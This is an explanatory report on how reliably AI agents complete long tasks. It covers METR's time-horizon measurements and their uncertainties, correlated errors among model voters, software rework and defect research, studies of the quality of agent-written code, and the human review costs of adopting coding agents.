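Some research work resembles the puzzle, such as converting thousands of files by a fixed rule, though an agent could often write a program to do that instead. The error in the week-long training project was different, because a random split of the questions was a sensible response to the instruction as given. A panel of voters who saw only that step would probably have approved it. To catch the mistake, one of them would have had to think of searching for reworded questions.

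### Mistakes that voters share

Even in the puzzle, the errors were not fully independent, though an early test did not show this. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 sample moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. The test was weak because, with about one error in a thousand moves, each run would contain only about ten errors, and independent runs would almost never share one. It could rule out heavy overlap but not a few moves that were unusually hard for the model.

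The full run contained such moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the length limit was lenient and software repaired badly formatted answers. Discarding suspicious answers reduced that number.

One move took 18 votes to decide. In the published examples, two wrong answers made the same illegal move after the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end. They put the moved disk in different places in the new list, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong vote. The right answer eventually won with more votes, but only because the model still gave it more often than any other.

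Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike, but different models still often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so if a company replaces every member of a panel with a better model, the panel may make fewer errors in total but miss a larger share of them.

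## What task-horizon benchmarks show

METR's time-horizon measurements cover stronger models and more realistic work than most of the controlled experiments. They are also the longest record of how agents' success on long tasks has changed across model generations.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with the 170 tasks whose results Ord later reanalysed. Sixty-six of these are single actions that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Most of the others are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering. For example, one nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing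 trading strategies by a factor of 30.

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by their successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For tasks with a graded score, an attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

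Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. It gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t as

1/(1 + (t/T50)^β).

Here T50 is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, this is the difficulty-rating curve T50/(T50 + t). For any β, the 80% horizon is T50 divided by 4^(1/β). The models in the study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so β was between about 0.8 and 1.

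A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

### From seven months to 3.6

In the first series, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Overall, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Among models from 2024 alone, it doubled every 143 days. Epoch AI also found that several other measures of AI capability began to improve faster at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, though it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to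 verify.

METR (2026) revised the series in January with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks. The larger set was necessary because the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, as METR noted in a progress report the following month (METR, 2026).

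The new task set also soon became too easy to measure the best agents reliably. *The Autonomous Frontier* lists METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with an upper bound of 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

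A 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is easiest to estimate when the agent fails at many longer tasks and succeeds at many shorter ones. If it succeeds at nearly everything, the horizon is longer than most of the tasks tested, and a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Its main results, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

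### What longer horizons imply about errors

If the hazard rate is constant, it equals 0.69 divided by the 50% horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon therefore has a hazard of about 1.7% per hour of work, measured in human time. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so the hazard falls to a tenth. At the older rate of a doubling every 207 days, the hazard would fall to about 30% of its starting value in a year.

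The hazard can fall tenfold with a smaller cut in mistakes if agents also recover from more of them. In the model with sound, contaminated and failed runs, the hazard would fall that far if the rate of new errors and the share of errors that end in failure each dropped to a little under a third of their starting values.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such changes by reading 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, but o1 did so in only 2. This suggests that newer models respond better to their mistakes. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Because o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures also came from harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues did not include successful runs in the comparison, where most repaired mistakes would be.

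The constant-hazard calculation also assumes that failures are random, but many are not. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

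The same pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that all of an agent's runs at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases if runs were independent and depended only on the agent and the task's length. The runs actually had the same outcome in 83% of cases.

A rising horizon therefore largely reflects growth in the set of tasks that agents can do reliably, as well as fewer random slips. Running GPT-5 again would have helped with the third of tasks where its results varied, but not with the third where it always failed. Those tasks needed a better model, different tools or outside help, but a new model can turn a whole group of such failures into successes at once.

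### A thousand-hour project

Suppose a company gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a project that would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months. The project is 25 times as long as the horizon. Under a constant hazard, the agent's chance of success is 0.5^25, or about 3 in 100 million. On the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the chance is 0.5^(25^0.6), or about 1 in 120, which is about 280,000 times as high.

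The table adds METR's logistic curve, with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% horizon. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Curve | Success on 1,000 hours now | Success after one year | Time until 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 in 100 million | 18% | 27 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 in 120 | 30% | 33 months |
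| METR's logistic curve | 1 in 17 | 31% | 30 months |

The shape of the curve strongly affects estimates of what an agent could do today, but it affects forecasts much less. After one more year on the trend, the estimates would differ by less than a factor of two. On all three curves, the agent would reach a 50% chance of success after about 17 months, because that only requires the horizon to grow from 40 hours to 1,000. The curves that give a higher chance of success today would take longer to reach 90%, because success on them changes more slowly with task length.

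None of the curves is based on data at this length. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours, so even the least extreme row requires extrapolating to more than thirty times that length.

These are also the chances for a single attempt without outside checks. If someone could divide the project into 25 one-week pieces and reliably recognise a finished piece, the agent would need about two attempts at each, or 2,000 hours of work in total. This estimate holds only if retries are independent, which is doubtful because GPT-5 repeatedly failed on the same tasks.

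### Does reliability keep pace?

In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. It does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

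When the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon stays a fixed number of doublings behind. If it is four to six times shorter, it is 2 to 2.6 doublings behind. That lag was 14 to 18 months at the old rate and would be 7 to 9 months at the new one. The lag is much longer for work that must almost never fail. At the new rate, the 99% horizon would reach a given length 22 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and about three years after it with κ = 0.6.

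Estimates for individual models look less tidy. The table gives METR's figures as first published, except those for GPT-4, which come from Time Horizon 1.1. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) includes the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
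| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reliability could seem to be falling behind. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, but the 80% horizon grew only 2.5-fold. If this were a real trend, the length of tasks agents attempt would be growing much faster than the length they can complete reliably, and a growing share of their output would need checking.

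But the ratio depends on the steepness β, which METR's original method estimates separately for each model, and there are few long tasks to estimate it from. Nguyen and Fithian compared this method with one that gives every model the same steepness, which keeps the ratio constant. The common steepness gave better predictions on 11 of 12 measures when they tested both methods on families of tasks left out of the fitting. This suggests that much of the variation in the table is noise. The test could still miss a slow drift in the ratio, and the correction that METR made in March also affected the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate. Reliability has probably kept pace on METR's tasks, staying several months behind the 50% horizon, and the evidence for a widening gap is weak.

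### How much to trust the hours

Human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Across all 228 tasks, 29% had lengths estimated by an expert instead of taken from successful timed attempts. In the November 2026 update, most human times are estimates. The timed attempts have problems too, because METR calculates a task's length only from the successes, and in the original study people failed at about half of their attempts at tasks lasting a minute or more.

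ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so the usual method may understate what agents can do. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

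The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. At the current rate, even a factor of 2.3 shifts the trend by only about four months. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time itself. Suppose a horizon appears to rise from 4 hours to 40 in a year, but the "40-hour" tasks would really take people 20 hours. The true increase would then be fivefold, and the doubling time 5.2 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

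The choice of human times can greatly change the measured doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with its own time estimates, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, half the 143 days from their own tasks. They suggest that SWE-bench's estimates may be too low for the easier problems, because those estimates are for a programmer who already knows the project. Underestimating the times for easier problems makes the growth look faster.

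Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They question what the units of the exponential trend mean, but not the trend itself. Their curves relate how long tasks take humans to how hard they are for AI without assuming a straight line, and these curves predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

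They also gave each AI an ability score that they did not convert into human hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the improved horizons they had calculated. METR's trend may therefore track growing ability well even where its conversion into hours is wrong.

The conversion matters most for the newest models, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond a day of human work. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for longer tasks to follow the same pattern as shorter ones. If two-week tasks were barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, the horizon could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement. If difficulty rose steeply, the horizon could stall while models kept getting better. In other fields the conversion can fail altogether. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time humans needed had little relation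 to whether AI succeeded.

The hours in a task horizon are also those of someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave agents a small set of real changes to METR's own software, and timed outside contractors and the software's maintainers on the same changes. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced team member between two and eight hours. The experienced member's time is more relevant to research acceleration, since most of the people agents would replace or assist at AI companies know their projects well.

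METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance on both improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that progress is not confined to tidy tasks, though even the messy tasks had automatic scoring. In later work, METR found that agents' success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

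Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work inside AI companies is even further from these benchmarks, and that its 80% horizons are tens of times shorter than an extrapolation from METR's results implies. If the gap stayed that size, it would delay the use of agents for long projects by a year or two. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening, which would mean that reliability on real work is growing more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

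### Work that needs judgement

For the November update, METR also tested agents on tasks that no program can score. One task was to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

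These results are directly relevant to whether checking can improve as fast as the models do. The first task tested whether a model could build an evaluation, which is a kind of verifier, that experts would trust. The second tested whether a model could act as a verifier itself when there was no answer key.

In one year, METR's rating of models at designing evaluations rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. This could plausibly be the start of the same improvement that agents have already made in coding. But the two ratings do not give a rate of improvement to compare with the tenfold yearly growth in horizons, and the recent models still did not produce an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

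AI may also improve more slowly at such work. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics, where a program can reward a correct answer immediately. Developers cannot reward a good choice of research direction in the same way if its value takes months to appear. It is unknown how much skill carries over from coding and mathematics to choosing research directions, and METR has too few judgement tasks to settle the question. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

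METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, shows the same division. METR (2026) judged the model substantially more capable than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on the model's strong results at speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

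## Defects and rework in software, before and after AI

Benchmarks score an agent's work as soon as it finishes, but many software mistakes surface weeks or years after people have accepted the work. Programmers have kept records of these mistakes since the 1970s, and the field has kept growing over that time despite constant errors.

### What programmers' own mistakes cost

*Rework* is effort spent redoing or repairing work that people thought was finished. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) estimated that software projects spent 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, meaning effort spent fixing problems that someone could have found earlier or prevented. The estimate excludes changes that a team makes after learning from a prototype what users want.

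Rework wastes a share of a team's effort but doesn't put a ceiling on its speed. A team that loses 45% of its effort to rework would be about 1.8 times as fast if it never made an avoidable mistake. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, estimates that a similar share, almost half, of the money spent on a large system over a 25-year life goes to finding and fixing bugs (Jones, 2012).

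Despite that spending, developers removed an average of about 85% of defects before release and essentially never all of them, according to *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter of *The Economics of Software Quality*. Jones writes in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that most forms of testing find less than 35% of bugs, and that all tests together seldom find more than 85%. Four independent tests that each found 35% would together find 82%. Reviews by colleagues found more than most single forms of testing, with a median of about 60%, though individual studies ranged from 31% to 93%. Boehm and Basili add that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different kinds of defect, so it helps to use several of them.

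*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) measures a program's size in function points, which count what the program does for its users, regardless of the language it is written in. In its worked example, a program of 1,000 function points with five defects per function point starts with 5,000 defects. If developers remove 85% of them before release, 750 remain.

Programs like that work because most of their defects do little harm. Boehm and Basili mention nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. The simple compounding formula, p^n, assumes that every step must be right, so it greatly overstates the risk of failure in software, where an error usually breaks only one function.

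### The dispute over late fixes

In the example of the week-long assignment, a mistake that a few lines of code could have fixed on Monday took forty new runs to fix on Friday. Software engineers have long believed that problems generally become more expensive to fix the later they are caught. The first item on Boehm and Basili's list is that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during early design. For small, noncritical systems, they thought the ratio was closer to five.

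In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that software issues become harder to resolve the later they are addressed, and found little. Nearly every citation for the claim led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related work. Only nine sources drew on real projects, and other researchers could no longer check most of their data. One later report listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only one had real project data and several were made-up examples.

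They then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their defects and their working time by the minute. Requirements errors took a median of 13 minutes to resolve when found in the first review and 24 minutes when found in system testing, near the end. For coding errors, the figures were 10 and 13 minutes. Only one increase was large enough to stand out statistically, a threefold rise for planning errors that weren't found until developers tested individual parts of the program.

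This is good evidence against a universal law, but it leaves much of the old claim untested. The data stop at delivery, while the 100-to-one ratio is about what happens afterwards. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method built around early reviews, and teams that review this carefully may catch the mistakes that would otherwise spread and take the most effort to fix. Two of the researchers worked at the institute that developed the method.

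The measure also matters for AI research. Menzies and colleagues counted the time people spent finding a defect, repairing it and checking the repair. In the Monday example, that time would be short even on Friday, because the repair is still a few lines long. Most of the added work would be repeating the experiments. Agents can make late edits to code very quickly, but that does not reduce the computing a spoiled experiment has already used.

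### Repairs that create new defects

A repair is itself a change to the program, and it can go wrong. Suppose each fix creates b new defects on average. Removing one defect then takes one fix, plus b fixes for the defects that the first one created, plus b² for the defects those created, and so on. The total is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b).

If each fix introduces an average of b new defects, each original defect takes an average of 1.25 fixes at b = 0.2, two at 0.5, and ten at 0.9. Once b reaches 1, each fix introduces on average as many defects as it removes, and the expected number of fixes is infinite.

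Published values of b are rare. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* assumes in its worked example that 7% of fixes introduce a new defect. At that rate, removing all 5,000 defects would take about 5,400 fixes, so bad fixes add only about 8% to the work. Menzies and colleagues observed that defects introduced by fixes arose almost entirely during testing and very rarely during inspections, which suggests that fixing a program is riskier once its parts are running together.

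At such low values, b could double without much effect on the total. But it might keep rising as a program gets harder to understand, because a programmer or agent who can't follow how the parts depend on one another is more likely to break one part while fixing another. Agents could therefore make later repairs riskier by leaving the code more tangled, even if every change they submit is correct.

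### What happened when projects adopted AI

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, found signs of this tangling in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers matched 806 projects that began using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They compared how the two groups changed from month to month, so that earlier differences between them would not count as effects of Cursor.

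In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for possible faults rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

He and colleagues find that complexity and warnings slow later work, but they estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the speed gain from Cursor. They think the gain faded probably because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. The rise in warnings came mostly from having more code to scan. Once they allowed for the projects' size and pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9% more complex.

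Warnings are not defects, and half of these projects had three contributors or fewer. Surveys cover larger organisations, but they rely on what people report. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year about throughput (how quickly changes reach users) and instability (how often releases need urgent repair or incidents force unplanned releases). In 2024, it estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), with nearly 5,000 respondents, found that people who used and trusted AI more reported higher throughput, but they still reported higher instability.

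In the same survey, 59% of respondents asked about code quality said AI had improved their code, and 10% said it had made it worse. Quality and instability could both increase if each change is a little better but teams push out more changes than their testing and release systems can handle, which is roughly DORA's explanation. However, the survey compares heavy and light users at one point in time, so it cannot show that AI caused the instability.

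More alarming figures circulated in 2026, after DORA published a guide to calculating the financial return on AI in software, which InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) describes. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the guide, gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to a program) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. The two numbers can't describe the same teams unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half, so they are a poor basis for any estimate. The post also reports that the guide's financial model raises the share of changes that fail from 5% to 6%, which is a more believable increase. A team that also shipped 50% more changes would have 80% more failures.

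### Do agents' changes need more fixing?

Project averages mix the work of people and agents. Several studies separate them, and they do not all agree.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked merged pull requests in popular open-source projects to see whether a later change repaired what each one had done. They compared 2,012 pull requests by agents with 4,063 by people, nearly all from the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' changes needed such a fix, against 2.3% of the people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). A language model judged which later changes were real fixes, and a human check confirmed 90% of those it accepted.

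Part of the gap may come from lighter review rather than worse code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so developers may have found mistakes after the merge that a reviewer would have caught before it.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports the opposite result, that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. The study searched for commits (saved changes) whose descriptions contained words such as "crash" or "fix", then traced the repaired code back to the change that introduced the bug. However, a keyword search also picks up many changes that fix nothing important.

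Such results also depend on whose fixes a study counts. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that made a change also wrote 70% of the fixes to it, and people wrote 27%. People wrote 89% of the fixes to human changes. If an agent's change needed 1.6 times as many fixes as a person's, people would still write only about half as many fixes for it, so a study that counted only people's fixes would underestimate how many fixes agents' changes need.

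Studies may also cover different agents, depending on whether they look at pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. They found that studies based on pull requests miss 79% of the projects whose commits show use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while studies based on commits miss nearly all users of OpenAI's Codex. Only 130 of the 6,774 agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues collected came from Claude Code.

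Another way to look for bad code is to see how soon someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. With each pull request weighted equally, people and agents changed agent-written lines at about a 17% lower rate than human-written lines. This is evidence that agents don't produce throwaway code, but weaker evidence that the code is correct, since a line can also survive because nobody uses it or because people are afraid to change it.

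The rates of follow-up fixes give only a rough estimate of b for agents, because most of the merged changes were not repairs and the rates leave out defects that nobody noticed within a month. If every change, including every repair, had a 3.7% chance of needing another fix, each original defect would take an average of 1.04 fixes, compared with 1.02 at the human rate. About 23% of agents' changes were followed by a fix in the same files, though many of those fixes were unrelated. Even if all of them had been for new defects, each original defect would take only 1.3 fixes. Agents in 2025 were therefore far from the point at which repair never ends.

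### Fewer defects per change, more changes

It is harder to tell whether defects per unit of delivered function are rising or falling, because none of these studies compares defects per function point across model generations. *Will It Survive?* gives weak evidence of improvement. Code from the agent Devin lasted about as long as human code over the whole period, but Devin's code merged after mid-May 2025 lasted longer.

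The most recent evidence comes from CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests programs. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the company's newsletter, summarises 22 million of these automatic runs from August 2026. It reports that developers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds at the start of the year. By August, success rates on the main version of programs had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken builds sooner, even though each run included more checks. Better models could explain the improvement, as could teams learning to use them. The data cover only errors that a test can detect.

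The studies suggest that agents' changes were somewhat more error-prone than people's in 2025 and that the rate of detectable errors has fallen since. The total number of defects can still rise. If a team makes three times as many changes and each contains a third fewer defects, it has twice as many defects.

Counting defects per change or per line can also mislead. If an agent writes 200 lines where a person would write 100, and makes 30% fewer mistakes per line, the same function ends up with 40% more defects. Jones makes the related objection that measuring by lines of code penalises languages that need fewer lines. The extra complexity found in the Cursor study suggests this could happen in practice, though the study predates the current models.

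The additional defects slow a team less if it can repair them quickly. The table starts from the human baseline, where rework takes 45 of every 100 hours, and assumes that agents make all other work ten times faster.

| Speed of repair | Rework needed for the same output | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | unchanged | 10 | 45% |
| 10 times faster | 60% more | 7.9 | 57% |
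| 3 times faster | unchanged | 4.9 | 73% |
| 3 times faster | 60% more | 3.4 | 81% |
| unchanged | unchanged | 2.0 | 89% |

In this example, a 60% rise in rework does less damage than repair that speeds up less than writing. AI can therefore offset a higher defect rate if it speeds up debugging about as much as it speeds up coding. Some evidence suggests that debugging is keeping up, at least for errors that someone has noticed. In 2025, agents wrote most of the fixes to their own merged changes, and about three quarters of those fixes included no commits from a person. CircleCI's figures on broken builds also suggest that debugging is keeping up.

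But faster repair has not helped the typical team finish work faster. In CircleCI's data, activity on unfinished branches of programs rose by 40% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while activity on the main version rose by only 17%. The median project still updated its main version about 1.7 times a day, much as in the previous quarter. The most active 5% pulled further ahead, from 9.1 to 10.4 times the median. Confident Commit suggests that most teams are using their new capacity to start more work than they can review and integrate. If so, the bottleneck has moved to review and integration, though some teams have evidently avoided it.

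### Code written for a single experiment

Much research code is short-lived. A researcher writes a script, runs an experiment, reads the result and never opens the file again. Several of the problems above hardly apply to such a script, because nobody maintains it and it isn't used long enough for its complexity to slow anyone down. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to write, and conceded that this might not be worthwhile for short-lived programs where little is at stake.

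For an experiment, though, the stakes depend on the result, not on how long the script lasts. The closest pre-AI comparison is probably the spreadsheet, which also tends to have one author, few tests and a final number that people act on. Boehm and Basili describe a 1987 experiment in which experienced users built 27 spreadsheets. The users felt confident in their work, but 44% of the spreadsheets contained serious errors, mostly in the formulas. Later laboratory studies found errors in 35% to 90% of spreadsheets.

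When production software crashes or sends a wrong bill, some of its thousands of users complain. IBM could draw on years of such complaints for the checks that made its products dependable enough to sell. An error in an analysis script is harder to notice, because the script may run only once and a wrong accuracy score looks just like a right one. Low rates of follow-up fixes in popular projects are therefore weak evidence of how often agents' experiments are wrong.

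When AI makes coding fast, there is less reason to leave short-lived programs untested. If an agent can write a second, independent version of an analysis in minutes, the extra 50% is trivial compared with an experiment that uses hundreds of chips for a week. The second version helps only if it isn't based on the same misunderstanding as the first.

AI companies also have research code that lasts for years, such as training frameworks, data pipelines and the programs that score models. Hundreds of experiments may depend on it, just as BLOOM's training depended on a shared library with a hidden bug. The evidence from production software applies more directly to this code, including the risk that rapid additions by agents make later repairs harder. An error in a discarded script can also affect shared training code, because a setting chosen with the script may stay there for years. Researchers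 who count follow-up fixes would miss the original error, since nobody fixes a discarded script.

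## What it costs to check AI work

If most teams now start more work than they can review, the time and computing power needed for each check matter as much as the number of defects. A test suite can check a change to a program in seconds, while a fair comparison of two training methods can occupy hundreds of chips for weeks. Software companies usually still check code by having a person read it.

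### Trials with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced developers. They completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. Those tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

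Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted less than 44% of what it generated. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% is about 11 minutes, equal to more than half of the 19-minute slowdown.

Those models are long out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom were in the original trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for those ten (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more).

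Both intervals include zero effect, but the larger problem was selection. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, so the trial could not measure that tenfold gain. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made the time they recorded for each task less reliable.

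METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the size of the selection effect. The overall speed-up was 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of engineers at AI companies, but that estimate concerns newer models and different people.

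Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid the selection problem. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only these two models, so it does not measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. The task is also unusually easy to check, because running the script shows how fast it is.

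### Queues for human review

Company records cover far more people than the trials. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could estimate what changed after adoption.

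| Measure | Change after adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Finished items in the firm's task tracker | +14% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +60% |
| Duration of the review itself | +59% |
| Labour spent on coding | −23% |
| Labour spent on review | +43% |

The rise in finished items is of borderline statistical significance. If these estimates are right, each finished item needed about 32% less coding labour and 26% more review labour. A team that used to spend five hours coding for every hour of review would need about 22% less labour per item with agents, because the extra review would offset only part of the saving in coding.

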